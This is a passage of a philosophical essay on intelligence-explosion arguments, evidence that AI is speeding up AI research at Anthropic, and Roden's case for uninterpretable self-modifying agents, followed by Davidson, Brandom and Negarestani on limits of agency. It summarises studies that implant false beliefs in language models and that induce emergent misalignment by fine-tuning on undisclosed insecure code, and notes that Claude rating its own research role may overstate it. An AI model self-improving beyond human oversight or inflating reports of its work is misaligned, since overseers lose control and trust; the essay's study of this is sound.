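If each gain is instead 120% of the last, ten rounds add about 260 points and thirty rounds add nearly 12,000. The total has no bound if that ratio holds forever, but if the ratio falls to 80% after ten rounds, the total gain stays below about 466 points. People watching the first ten rounds would see the same figures in both cases.

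Shrinking gains can also add up without limit. If they are 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, their sum eventually passes any number, but so slowly that the first 100 points take 12,367 rounds. Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, with successive increases of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, does have a ceiling, about 21% above the starting level.

Rounds can also get shorter. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" in which machines design faster processors and then run on them. If the first round takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. In the strict sense, a "singularity" combines shorter rounds with larger gains, so that both speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers uses the word for the intelligence explosion alone.

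Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the explosion as a question about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment". One can put the same idea into a growth equation:

d*I*/d*t* = *c* *I*ʳ

Here *I* is the level of intelligence, d*I*/d*t* is how fast it rises, and *c* stands for everything else that affects research, such as money and chips. The exponent *r* is the returns, meaning how strongly present intelligence speeds up further progress. Suppose *I* starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year.

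- If *r* is below 1, growth continues but its percentage rate falls. With *r* = 1/2, a hundredfold increase takes 180 years.
- If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and the same increase takes about 46 years.
- If *r* is above 1, the percentage rate itself rises. With *r* = 3/2, a hundredfold increase takes 18 years, and *I* becomes infinite after 20.

The infinity shows that the equation has stopped describing anything physical. Even when *r* is well below 1, *I* has no ceiling, because the equation contains no limit. Using it to show that intelligence has no limit would therefore be circular. A limit *K* has to be added, for example by multiplying the right-hand side by (1 − *I*/*K*), which makes growth stop at *K*.

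### Three conclusions and what each requires

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the acceleration will cause a discontinuity in human history. This division is useful because people draw conclusions of very different strength from the same argument.

The modest claim is that AI will speed up AI research. This requires only machines that do some of the work faster than people would, not AI+ or even AI in Chalmers's sense. In the growth equation, a fixed amount of help raises *c*, which speeds up progress by a constant factor. Help that increases as the machines improve makes *r* positive. Neither case implies runaway progress.

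The conclusion that there will be minds far above ours requires the proportionality thesis to hold over a limited range, and enough room above the human level. Chalmers notes that he can restrict the thesis to a certain class of systems and to, say, a hundred rounds, provided that this is enough to reach superintelligence. The conclusion does not require the rounds to get faster. Forty-nine rounds of 10% improvement would produce the same machine if each took ten years, though the process would take almost five centuries.

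The conclusion that there is no limit requires that the thesis hold for every round and that no physical barrier exist. Chalmers rejects this conclusion, arguing that the process can't continue indefinitely if current physics is right, or even if energy is finite. He claims that machines might push speed and intelligence to the limits of what is physically possible, and that human brains are unlikely to be close to those limits. That would make the future unbounded in degree, because the limit would not be near the human level.

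Even on the strongest of these conclusions, all the machines in the series would still be wide descendants of humanity. The break would be in their abilities. They could be as far above us in ability as we are above mice without thinking in an alien way.

### Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits

The most direct objection to the third premise is that improvements become harder to find. Chalmers replies that a 10% gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. He says that even among humans, relatively small differences in design ability have large effects. For example, Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This comparison doesn't help much, because it concerns people who could have worked on the same problem at the same time, whereas each successive machine would face the problems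 the last one couldn't solve. If the problems get harder faster than the machines get better at design, the gains will shrink even though each machine is a better designer than the last.

His stronger reply is that a limited increase in intelligence, combined with a large increase in speed, would still have some of the effects of an explosion. But that would be weak superhumanity in Vinge's terms, and it wouldn't support the comparison with mice.

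A designer who improves a system step by step might also reach a point from which every small change makes it worse. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely because a mind could change in so many directions. Designers can also jump to a quite different design that they can see is promising. This seems right, but it shows only that one dead end needn't stop the process.

Bottlenecks affect speed rather than the height of the ceiling. The standard rule, called Amdahl's law, is that if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

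1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. If writing code took up 90% of a project and became ten times as fast, the project would go about five times as fast. Even if the code took no time at all, the project would go no more than ten times as fast, because the remaining 10% would still take as long as before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. As Claude produced more code, the human reviewers became the constraint.

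Companies could automate the reviewing as well, but that would move the bottleneck, perhaps to experiments. Testing an idea about training often means training a model, which takes as long as the chips need, however quickly the researcher thinks. Better researchers can waste fewer experiments, but they would still need some. Vinge described a similar stall, in which people fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, so performance levels off, leaving very powerful machines but no runaway improvement.

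Chalmers accepts that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, which would probably find ways to exploit more. This is a good answer to the doubt that machines could get far above the human level, but it doesn't answer the objection that they couldn't improve forever, which he doesn't dispute.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic set out three scenarios in June 2026. In the first, progress stalls because the exponential trends turn out to be S-curves or because shortages of energy and chips slow them down. In the second, efficiency keeps rising while people still choose the direction. The third is full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic thought a stall unlikely because no flattening was visible. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an S-curve is very hard to distinguish from an exponential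 early on when the data are noisy. On the usual S-curve, absolute growth keeps speeding up until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, and at a tenth of the ceiling the percentage growth rate has fallen by only a tenth.

### Whether AI research by AI compounds

Test scores can't settle whether the feedback is working. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the example of CORE-Bench, in which a model must rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm its results. In fifteen months, AI systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time to saturating the test. But, as the company acknowledges, public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. Measuring that requires evidence from inside the companies.

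Early evidence from inside AI companies was poor. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used its models, that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support this conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

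Another approach is to look for a bend in the trend of the models' abilities. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's own estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. If the bend comes at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. If it comes one model later, at Opus 4.6, the rate rises from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times. Moving the bend by one model more than doubles the estimated acceleration, so we can learn very little about the underlying process from the estimate. The acceleration comes from a jump to the model Mythos Preview that took only two months, and one good model could come from a single discovery that doesn't repeat.

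Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, provides a more direct measure. Its R&D Automation Index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. Mint explains in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that at AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none was fully autonomous.

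The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels, including 378 at the finest. Claude then investigated how people and machines carried out each task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. If Claude overestimates its own contribution, the result would be inflated, and a second Claude model wouldn't correct a bias that both share. That bias would not as easily explain a rise from almost nothing in six months, unless it had changed a great deal in that time.

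Even an accurate index would measure how much of the work Claude leads, not how much faster the work goes. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly while nothing else changed, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, if people spend the time they save on checking. Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. That is an enormous addition to its research staff, but thousands of agents waiting for the same chips will add much less than you would expect from their number.

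Two months later, the outside group METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had seen scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, though it is hard to say exactly how much. He said METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself, but that the pace could accelerate further by default.

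Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If the doubling is real, it supports the modest conclusion about faster progress, although more money, staff and chips could have caused part of it. It doesn't show that the gains compound as an explosion requires. In the growth equation, progress speeds up whenever *r* is above zero. With *r* = 1/2, the pace doubles once intelligence has quadrupled, but the percentage growth rate falls throughout. Testing the proportionality thesis would require measuring how much each of several generations of models added to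 the next, with the same chips and people, rather than the change in total pace over one year.

Some of the people best placed to continue this process have begun to discuss limiting it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that, because of uncertainty about alignment, developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. His counterpart at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Laboratories would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This would be a motivational defeater, the kind Chalmers considered most likely. Vinge expected competition to overcome any such restraint, which is a reason for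 making the limits common. A limit on pretraining loss alone would be easy to get around, because a company could stay within it and still use reinforcement learning to make its models better at research.

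## The argument that self-modifying minds could become uninterpretable

The machines in Good's series could be far more intelligent than people and still want and believe things as people do. David Roden has argued that technology could also produce agents whom nobody could understand in terms of beliefs and desires. Such a future would be unbounded in kind, meaning that its minds need not share any structure that humans use to understand minds. It would require very thorough self-modification, but not an intelligence explosion.

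In Roden's account, only agents can become posthuman, so how strange posthumans could be depends on what counts as an agent. He calls posthumanism "bounded" if its concept of agency is demanding, such as one that requires agents to answer to reasons within a community, and "unbounded" if the concept is permissive. In *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, Roden (2019) defends unbounded posthumanism, arguing that we have no future-proof knowledge of which agents are possible.

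Roden's own permissive concept is functional autonomy, which a self-maintaining system can have without having beliefs. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes Roden for not separating agency from moral agency, because a posthuman could act without being a moral agent. That criticism of his ethics is fair, but his argument about interpretation raises the more basic question of whether people could make sense of what such a being does.

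### The hyperplastic agent

A hyperplastic agent can change any part of its own structure, in as much detail as it likes, and remain an agent that can keep changing itself. People are merely plastic, so they can change themselves only in more limited ways. Someone whose unpleasant memories return with the taste of milk might need hours of therapy to get rid of them. In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, Roden imagines a hyperplastic agent that finds the neurons responsible, or whatever it has instead of neurons, and disconnects them.

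The argument also needs a premise about minds, which Roden takes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Davidson held that every mental event is a physical event, but that no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. His reason was that we ascribe beliefs and desires to a person in a way that makes sense of the person as a whole. If a man carries an umbrella on a sunny day, we might suppose that he expects rain. When we learn that he is returning it to a friend, we drop that supposition, although we have learned nothing about his brain. Physical descriptions don't have to make a person reasonable overall, so Davidson thought that no fixed scheme could translate between mental and physical descriptions.

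With its steps filled in, Roden's argument runs:

1. A hyperplastic agent can alter any of its physical states.
2. Each of its mental states is also a physical state, so for any belief or desire there is some alteration that would remove it.
3. No laws connect physical descriptions with mental ones.
4. So the agent can't reliably infer from a planned alteration what it will believe or want afterwards.
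5. So it can't use beliefs and desires to plan its alterations or to predict its own behaviour.
6. Other hyperplastic agents and human observers can't use them to predict it either.
7. So nobody can interpret it by means of beliefs and desires.

Roden supports the fifth step by pointing out that ordinary people can assume they will keep a belief until they meet evidence against it. A hyperplastic agent can't assume this, because one of its own alterations might remove the belief whatever the evidence. He grants that the agent would have some agenda, since it would want its alterations to leave it alive and still hyperplastic. But that agenda could refer only to states that the agent can infer from its physical make-up.

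Roden calls the result the "instrumental elimination" of belief-desire psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* describes two more familiar kinds of elimination. Beliefs might turn out not to exist, as demons did, or a more accurate science of the brain might replace talk of beliefs, as scientists now speak of infectious agents instead of germs. Roden's version requires neither, because even if hyperplastic agents had beliefs and people described them correctly, the descriptions would not help predict anything.

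Davidson's premise is controversial, and Roden assumes it without defending it. If strict laws did connect brains with beliefs, a hyperplastic agent could calculate what it would believe after each alteration. Roden therefore aims the argument mainly at philosophers who deny that science can reduce reasons to causes. Many of them also hold that every agent must be a reasoner, and Roden uses their denial to argue against this claim.

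### Prediction without laws

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third, because correlations can be reliable without strict laws. Anaesthetists have no law that connects brain chemistry with thoughts, yet they can predict very reliably that an anaesthetic will stop a patient from thinking. Davidson allowed for rough generalisations that link the mental and the physical, and denied only that anyone could refine them into strict laws.

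Roden anticipates this reply. He says that rough generalisations may work for creatures whose design stays fairly constant, but a hyperplastic agent is "protean", so what held in one phase of its existence may not hold in the next. This argument treats an agent that can change any part of itself as if it were always changing every part. Such an agent can also leave most of itself alone, and it would have good reason to do so if it cared what it would be like afterwards. The ability to make very fine alterations helps, because the smaller the alteration, the more of the agent's self-knowledge should carry over, although some small alterations have large effects.

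The agent could also alter a copy of itself and learn what the copy believed from what it said and did, as we do with friends. Davidson's premise rules out laws for deriving beliefs from physical facts, but not this method. Tests on a copy can mislead, since the copy will meet only some of the situations that the agent will meet later, but people interpret one another on worse evidence.

If the alteration turned out badly, the agent could restore its earlier state from a record. Roden accepts that mental states depend on physical ones, so restoring the physical state should bring back the old beliefs, apart from any that depend on the agent's surroundings. The agent can know this without knowing which physical states go with which beliefs. The altered version might not want to go back, so an unaltered copy would have to decide whether to restore it.

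Roden's own example creates another difficulty. To remove its memories of milk, the agent must know which of its physical parts produce them and be able to predict that disconnecting those parts will remove the memories without affecting the rest of its mind. According to the fourth step, the agent lacks this knowledge. An agent that has it can plan in psychological terms, and one that lacks it has very little control over its mind, even if it has great control over its physical parts.

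### Altering language models

No one can study a hyperplastic agent, but engineers can alter a language model's weights as finely as they like and observe what it does. It is disputed whether language models have beliefs, but they have states that play part of the role of beliefs, such as whatever leads a model to answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. There are no known laws for deriving these states from the weights, so experiments on these models are a fair but limited test of the fourth step.

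Finding a memory is less useful for changing it than the milk example suggests. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used a standard method to find which layers of a model mattered most when it recalled a fact. Knowing this was almost no help in choosing which layers to edit to change the fact.

Editing one fact in a model also tends to leave related facts unchanged. An edit that gives a boy a different father, for example, should also change the model's answers about his siblings. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing*, tested this with about 5,000 edits and found that the available methods did not change related facts consistently. This result fits Davidson's view that we can't ascribe beliefs one at a time.

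In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of implanting false beliefs in a model. They tested whether the model applied the new belief to loosely related problems and kept it when challenged. They also used probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it treats a statement as true. Direct edits to the weights did not implant beliefs deeply. Further training on invented documents that treated the false claim as true often did, unless the claim contradicted basic knowledge of the world. People can therefore deliberately install something like a belief, but the method that works best is more like teaching the model than editing its weights directly.

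Some alterations have effects that nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without disclosing that it was insecure. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the examples instead showed a user asking for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The experiment supports Roden because a narrow alteration changed something like the model's values in a way the researchers had not expected.

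Within months, however, researchers could predict some such changes. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) averaged a model's internal activity over answers that showed a trait, such as flattery, and subtracted the average over answers that didn't. The difference is a direction in the model's activity. Adding it while the model runs strengthens the trait, a technique called steering. The team then trained two small models on various datasets. The further training moved a model along the direction, the more strongly it tended to show the trait afterward, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. The team could also predict these shifts from the data before training.

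A correlation of 0.76 accounts for about 58% of the variation and one of 0.97 for about 94%, so these predictions are useful but much weaker than laws. Roden could reply that each direction is specific to one model and might be useless after a redesign. But the procedure for finding the directions is automatic, and an agent could repeat it after every redesign. It would fail only if the agent's behaviour no longer showed any recognisable traits. Roden can't assume that this would happen, because it is what he is trying to prove.

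### Use to the agent and use to us

People might still use beliefs and desires to understand an agent that had no use for them in understanding itself. A chess program has no need to think of itself as wanting anything, but a player who assumes that it wants to protect its queen will predict many of its moves. Roden would answer that a hyperplastic agent could defeat any such prediction by altering itself. But replacing the chess program during the game could also defeat the player's predictions, so the strength of his objection depends on how often such changes happen.

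Suppose each alteration has an independent 1% chance of unexpectedly removing a given belief. The belief has about a 90% chance of surviving ten alterations and a 37% chance of surviving a hundred, but almost no chance of surviving a thousand. If the agent altered itself once a year, people could interpret it fairly well between alterations. If it did so a thousand times a second, they probably couldn't. Whether people can interpret a self-modifying agent therefore depends on how fast it changes compared with how fast they can catch up.

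Interpreters could also draw on the agent's agenda. An agent that wants its physical states to meet certain conditions, and chooses alterations that it expects to meet them, seems to have beliefs and desires about those states, even if a desire for a particular voltage is peculiar. Roden might respond by dropping the assumption that the agent has an agenda. In his 2019 article on musical improvisation, he argues that improvisers must act in ways they cannot fully represent to themselves, so perhaps a hyperplastic agent could improvise its alterations. That would make it harder to interpret, but an agent that improvised changes to its own structure might easily destroy its ability to make more.

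By 2018 Roden was claiming less for the argument. He calls hyperplasticity an "ideal limit", admits that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible in worlds like ours, and presents the case as "salutary not demonstrative". If hyperplastic agents or something equivalent could arise through disconnection, he says, bounded posthumanism is false. Until someone shows that they could, the argument gives us a reason to be less confident that our psychology applies everywhere, but it doesn't refute those who think it must. It seems right to conclude, more modestly, that belief-desire psychology will become less reliable as minds alter themselves more deeply and more often.

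### Whether Roden contradicts himself

Roden has not always thought that people would be unable to interpret such beings. In 2010 he took speculative posthumanism to include the possibility that posthumans would be unintelligible in human terms, and he compared them to Kant's thing-in-itself, a reality beyond any possible human experience. But he also called the idea of principled limits on human thought philosophically objectionable, because it seems to require a fixed human nature.

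In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden took this objection further. He rejected the idea of a human cognitive essence, and so concluded that we have no grounds for calling posthumans uninterpretable in principle. His argument about hyperplastic agents came later. His *Curriculum Vitae* dates the chapter to 2012 and an essay on "posthuman hyperplasticity" to 2013. The later papers describe hyperplastic agents as "radically uninterpretable" and "uninterpretable for us", so he seems to have reversed his earlier position.

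The two positions are mostly compatible. The chapter denies that there is anything humans could never understand by any means. The later argument concerns only one means, belief-desire psychology, and would apply to anyone who relied on it, human or not. Roden leaves room for other means when he concludes that we couldn't understand hyperplastic agents "without abandoning the conceptual framework we currently use to understand ourselves".

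The chapter's suggestion that go-betweens might interpret posthumans for us is harder to defend. They could work for posthumans with a stable non-linguistic way of thinking. If the later argument were sound, they couldn't work for hyperplastic agents, because a translation into beliefs and desires would be out of date as soon as the agent altered itself. Roden should therefore propose go-betweens only for some posthumans. He should also drop the phrase "uninterpretable for us", because it attributes the limit of one method to human beings in general.

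### Dark phenomena

Roden's second argument for unbounded posthumanism doesn't depend on hyperplastic agents. It concerns phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view. Some phenomenologists claim that by reflecting on their own experience, they can find structures that any experience of a world must have. If they are right, posthumans who experienced a world would share those structures with us.

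Roden replies in *Nature's Dark Domain* that some of our experience is "dark", meaning that having it gives us no understanding, even implicit, of its nature. Listeners can detect more than a thousand differences in frequency on average, but even trained musicians can identify far fewer musical intervals, and they often overlook mistunings about as large as the smallest differences that listeners can detect. People can distinguish about ten million colours and have some thirty words for them. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since someone can recognise a shade without having a name for it, but we still can't reliably identify very similar shades later, even if we could tell them apart side by side.

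In an experiment by the psychologist George Sperling, subjects saw twelve letters and numbers for 50 milliseconds. They reported seeing all or nearly all of them but could identify only about four. They may have experienced all twelve in detail and forgotten most of them before they could report them, or they may have had only a vague impression of an array and mistaken it for a detailed one. The subjects can't tell which by reflecting on the experience. Either account supports Roden's point that people can have an experience without knowing how detailed it is.

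The most important case is time. The philosopher Edmund Husserl held that we experience time as a continuous flow, and that this flow lets us experience lasting objects. To know by reflection that the flow is continuous, we would have to examine it at ever finer scales, which Roden thinks exceeds our powers of attention and memory. If the structure of experienced time is dark, we can't discover by reflection what every possible experience must be like. Roden (2014) concludes in *Evan Thompson on Dark Phenomena* that claims about the necessary conditions of cognition and agency are open to "empirical defeat", even when they contain some insight.

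This is a good reason not to infer the limits of all minds from introspection of our own. But it doesn't show that some possible mind lies outside those limits, since a claim can be true even if our support for it is poor. It also doesn't apply to views that base agency on language and social practice instead of experience. Roden argues separately that those views rely on an interpreter whose own agency they leave unexplained.

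Dark phenomena are also a poor model for uninterpretable agents. Roden insists that the dark parts of experience are not inaccessible, and that neuroscience or computer models might explain what reflection can't. If so, people who studied a posthuman might understand some parts of its mind better than it did.

### Giving up the concept of agency

In the 2018 paper, Roden starts with a version of unbounded posthumanism that keeps the concept of agents as self-maintaining systems. He then moves to a version with no definite concept of agency, because hyperplastic agents seem to have nothing fixed to maintain. This left him without criteria for disconnection.

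Roden presents the problem as a dilemma. If hyperplastic agents are agents we can't recognise, the concept of agency applies to things we can't apply it to, which seems absurd. If being an agent requires being recognisable as one, hyperplastic agents aren't agents. He thinks the second option reduces agency to whatever people now call agency, and that present practices are a bad guide to a future in which people may no longer exist.

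The first option is coherent. "Agent" could apply to things we would never recognise as agents, just as "star" applies to stars too distant to observe and "forgery" applies to forgeries no expert will ever detect. Roden could therefore have kept the first version and added that some agents will go unnoticed.

His description of hyperplastic agents also fits the first version better than he acknowledges. By definition, every change they make to themselves preserves their ability to make more. To keep that ability, they would need energy and have to repair damage, so they would be maintaining themselves even if nothing else about them stayed the same. The minimal concept of agency therefore applies to them.

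The second version would also deprive Roden of his best example. Hyperplastic agents count against bounded posthumanism only if they are agents, and without any concept of agency he would have no reason to say that they are. Someone who held that every agent must be a reasoner could reply that a hyperplastic system is just a very complex natural process, like a storm. With the first version, Roden can answer that a storm doesn't repair itself or look for new sources of energy, while an observer could see a hyperplastic system doing both without knowing whether it believed anything.

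## The argument that any agent must share our forms of reason

Roden's opponents have arguments for the claim that every agent must be a reasoner. If they are right, technology could change what posthumans are made of and how fast they think, but it couldn't produce an agent that didn't reason in some way people could follow. This is bounded posthumanism. Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, states it as an argument before attacking it:

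1. Certain conditions on thought and action apply to every agent.
2. Any agent that knows it is an agent can work out that these conditions apply to all agents.
3. Humans know that they are agents.
4. So humans can work out that all agents meet these conditions.
5. Posthumans would be agents.
6. So humans can know in advance that posthumans would meet them.

Premise 1 could be true without premise 2, since agency might have conditions that nobody could discover by reflection. The distinction matters later because most arguments on both sides bear on only one of the two premises.

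In *Posthuman Personhood* (2013), Daryl Wennemann proposes, following Kant, that an agent must be able to justify its actions by reasons and shared norms. Borrowing words from the moral philosopher Vincent Punzo, he describes a person as someone who can reflect on the world as a member of a community. A robot could meet this condition even if it had a very strange body, but a machine that was not answerable to anyone could not. This definition of a person shouldn't trouble Roden, who never said that posthumans would be persons. To limit what posthumans could be, Wennemann needs a reason to think that only persons can be agents.

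### Davidson on belief and translation

In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Donald Davidson argues that only creatures with language can have beliefs or act on reasons. To believe something is to hold it true, which he says requires grasping that it might be false. A believer therefore needs the concept of a belief as something that can be mistaken. Having this concept involves using it to attribute true and false beliefs to others about the same things, and that requires a shared language.

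To show why language matters, Davidson considers a dog that seems to know its master is home. If its master is also the president of the bank, does the dog know that the president of the bank is home? Nothing the dog does would settle the question, whereas a person could tell us.

The doubtful step in Davidson's argument is from having beliefs to having the concept of belief. A system can register an error and correct it without any idea of what an error is. Training a language model works this way, and nothing in the process needs to represent a belief as false. Davidson later answered such doubts by appealing to surprise. Someone who expects to find a coin in his pocket and finds none changes his mind and also notices that he was wrong. Noticing this does seem to require the concept of belief, but it is a sophisticated way of dealing with error, and Davidson doesn't show that every agent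 must be capable of it. A dog's internal state may be too coarse to match any English sentence and still guide the dog to the door.

His other argument, in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), is against the idea that a mind's concepts could be wholly unlike ours. People usually explain an alien conceptual scheme as a different way of organising the world, or as a different set of ideas that fits it. Davidson replies that organising the world requires distinguishing the things in it, so an alien language would have to pick out objects in some way we could recognise. To say that a set of ideas fits the world is only to say that it is true, so a wholly alien scheme would be a language that was largely true but impossible to translate. Davidson thinks we can't make sense of this, because our grasp of what makes a foreign sentence true depends on being able to state its meaning in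 our own language.

He also argues that disagreement requires a great deal of agreement. If someone says whales are fish, we can count this as a mistake about whales only if the speaker agrees with us about much else, for example that whales are large and live in the sea. If we could find no such agreement in the signals posthumans exchanged, we would have no reason to think they were saying anything.

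Critics have raised this argument against claims about current machines. In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi argues that language models construct an internal representational world rather than referring to the world outside, and Shane Denson brought up Davidson's critique when commenting on her work. But language models aren't a good test case, because they learned from human writing and translate between human languages very well.

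Thomas Nagel made the best-known objection to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagines people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. One of them could use Davidson's reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that nobody has thoughts that people like them can't understand. Davidson can reply that they would understand much of what adults say, and so could recognise adults as speakers. But this reply greatly loosens the limit on how much other minds can differ from ours. Posthumans could think mostly in ways we would never follow, provided we could translate enough to see that they were thinking.

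### Brandom's game of reasons

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) gives a fuller account of what reasoners do together. A trained parrot might squawk "red" whenever it saw something red. A person who says that something is red also takes on a commitment to what follows, such as that the thing is coloured, and others can hold the speaker to that. Brandom compares conversation to a game in which players keep score of what each has committed to and is entitled to say. The meaning of a sentence depends on which moves it permits and requires.

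No authority settles what follows from a remark. A bystander who sees Spiderman climbing a building may say so, but isn't yet entitled to say that Peter Parker is climbing it. A friend who knows that they are the same person will draw that conclusion from the bystander's remark. The two can understand each other without sharing all their beliefs, as long as they keep track of these differences.

Brandom developed this account partly out of dissatisfaction with Daniel Dennett's view that a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by attributing them to it. On this view, even a frog catching flies has beliefs. Brandom objects that only a thinker can attribute beliefs, so Dennett must explain what makes someone a thinker. If the frog's beliefs exist only because we attribute them, and ours exist only because someone else attributes them to us, the explanation never ends. Brandom's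 solution is a community whose members give their words meaning by treating one another as committed and entitled, without an outside interpreter.

If Brandom is right, any posthuman with thoughts of its own belongs to such a community. That community could be a society of machines that ignored people completely, so his bound is compatible with total disconnection from the human system.

### Negarestani and the continuing project of reason

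The philosopher Reza Negarestani uses Brandom's ideas to argue that intelligence could replace almost everything about its human form and still continue what humans began. In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), he considers what a simple automaton with sensors would need in order to think. He names it Kanzi, after a bonobo with a talent for artificial languages (Moynihan 2019, *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*). The automaton first gains causal and perceptual abilities, then the ability to use language, and finally a view of an objective world. Negarestani includes a curriculum for educating it.

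Negarestani defines mind by what it does. In his conversation with Mackay at the book's launch, he gives the example that if we judge something to be blue, we must accept that it is coloured and deny that it is red. A mind must be able to follow such connections between judgments and revise them. He thinks this requires a language and a community, but no particular kind of body. He also thinks that minds can revise their ways of perceiving, and that artificial languages could surpass natural ones in both grammar and meaning. An artificial general intelligence should therefore resemble humans in the functions that make thinking possible, but may differ in everything else.

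Negarestani's e-flux essay *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* treats being human as being able to enter the space of reasons. Any machine that could do so would be human in this sense, whatever it was made of. *The Inhuman* (Negarestani, 2022) adds that beings who construct themselves by their own rules must still understand the natural constraints on them, and change those constraints where they can, but they no longer treat the constraints as settling what they ought to be. A successor could therefore reject every human belief and still be continuous with us, provided that it had reasons.

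*Une finitude inhumaine / An Inhuman Finitude* quotes a 2025 essay that describes rationality as a set of practices that subject revisions to resistance, such as counterarguments and attempts at replication. This suggests a practical test for self-modifying machines. A machine that altered itself so that no objection could ever change its conclusions would have left the project of reason, even if it had become far more intelligent and kept all of human knowledge.

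According to Le's *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019), the second chapter of Negarestani's *Intelligence and Spirit* sets out to refute Roden's disconnection thesis, along with other accounts of posthuman machines. Negarestani calls unbounded posthuman intelligence a myth, and complains that its defenders never explain "what it means to call something intelligence" or which structures would let us identify it. Without constraints on what counts as intelligence, he argues, anything could have a mind, even a rock. He compares talk of radically alien machines to "apophatic theology", or negative theology. Roden himself makes the same comparison when discussing definitions of posthumans by what they lack.

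The objection about rocks doesn't apply to Roden's minimal agent, because that agent has to maintain itself and rocks don't. But it does apply to the later version of his view, which has no definite concept of agency, and this is another good reason for him to keep the earlier version.

Negarestani also argues that popular accounts of superintelligence assume abilities without justifying them. They describe a machine that pursues goals, revises its values and improves itself, which it could do only if it had some model of itself and of what would count as better. This is a serious point against hyperplastic agents, which need to know what they are altering. It is less clear that such self-knowledge requires a community, since a machine could measure its own performance without talking to anyone. Negarestani could answer that a machine has a standard only if it can be wrong about what the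 standard requires, and that this depends on others who can object. But a machine that could copy itself could produce those others.

Le thinks Nick Land is the main target of the book, although Negarestani never names him. Land claims that capitalism is producing an artificial intelligence wholly beyond our comprehension. Negarestani replies that sceptics about reason use reason to construct elaborate theories of what lies beyond it. Le thinks Land can answer all of Negarestani's objections, but this one seems fair against anyone who describes the incomprehensible in detail. However, it doesn't affect the more cautious claim that some minds might be incomprehensible.

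In the conversation with Mackay, Negarestani raises a doubt about his own position. If we recognise intelligence only by its similarity to our own reasoning, we may be projecting our image onto the universe. He says researchers in artificial general intelligence have neglected this question and ought to investigate it.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argues that there is a limit to how alien minds could be, and his argument doesn't rely on communities or interpreters. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he claims that humans are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that anyone can understand. A faster mind with more memory might understand something sooner, but people could catch up by using computers or enlarging their own memories.

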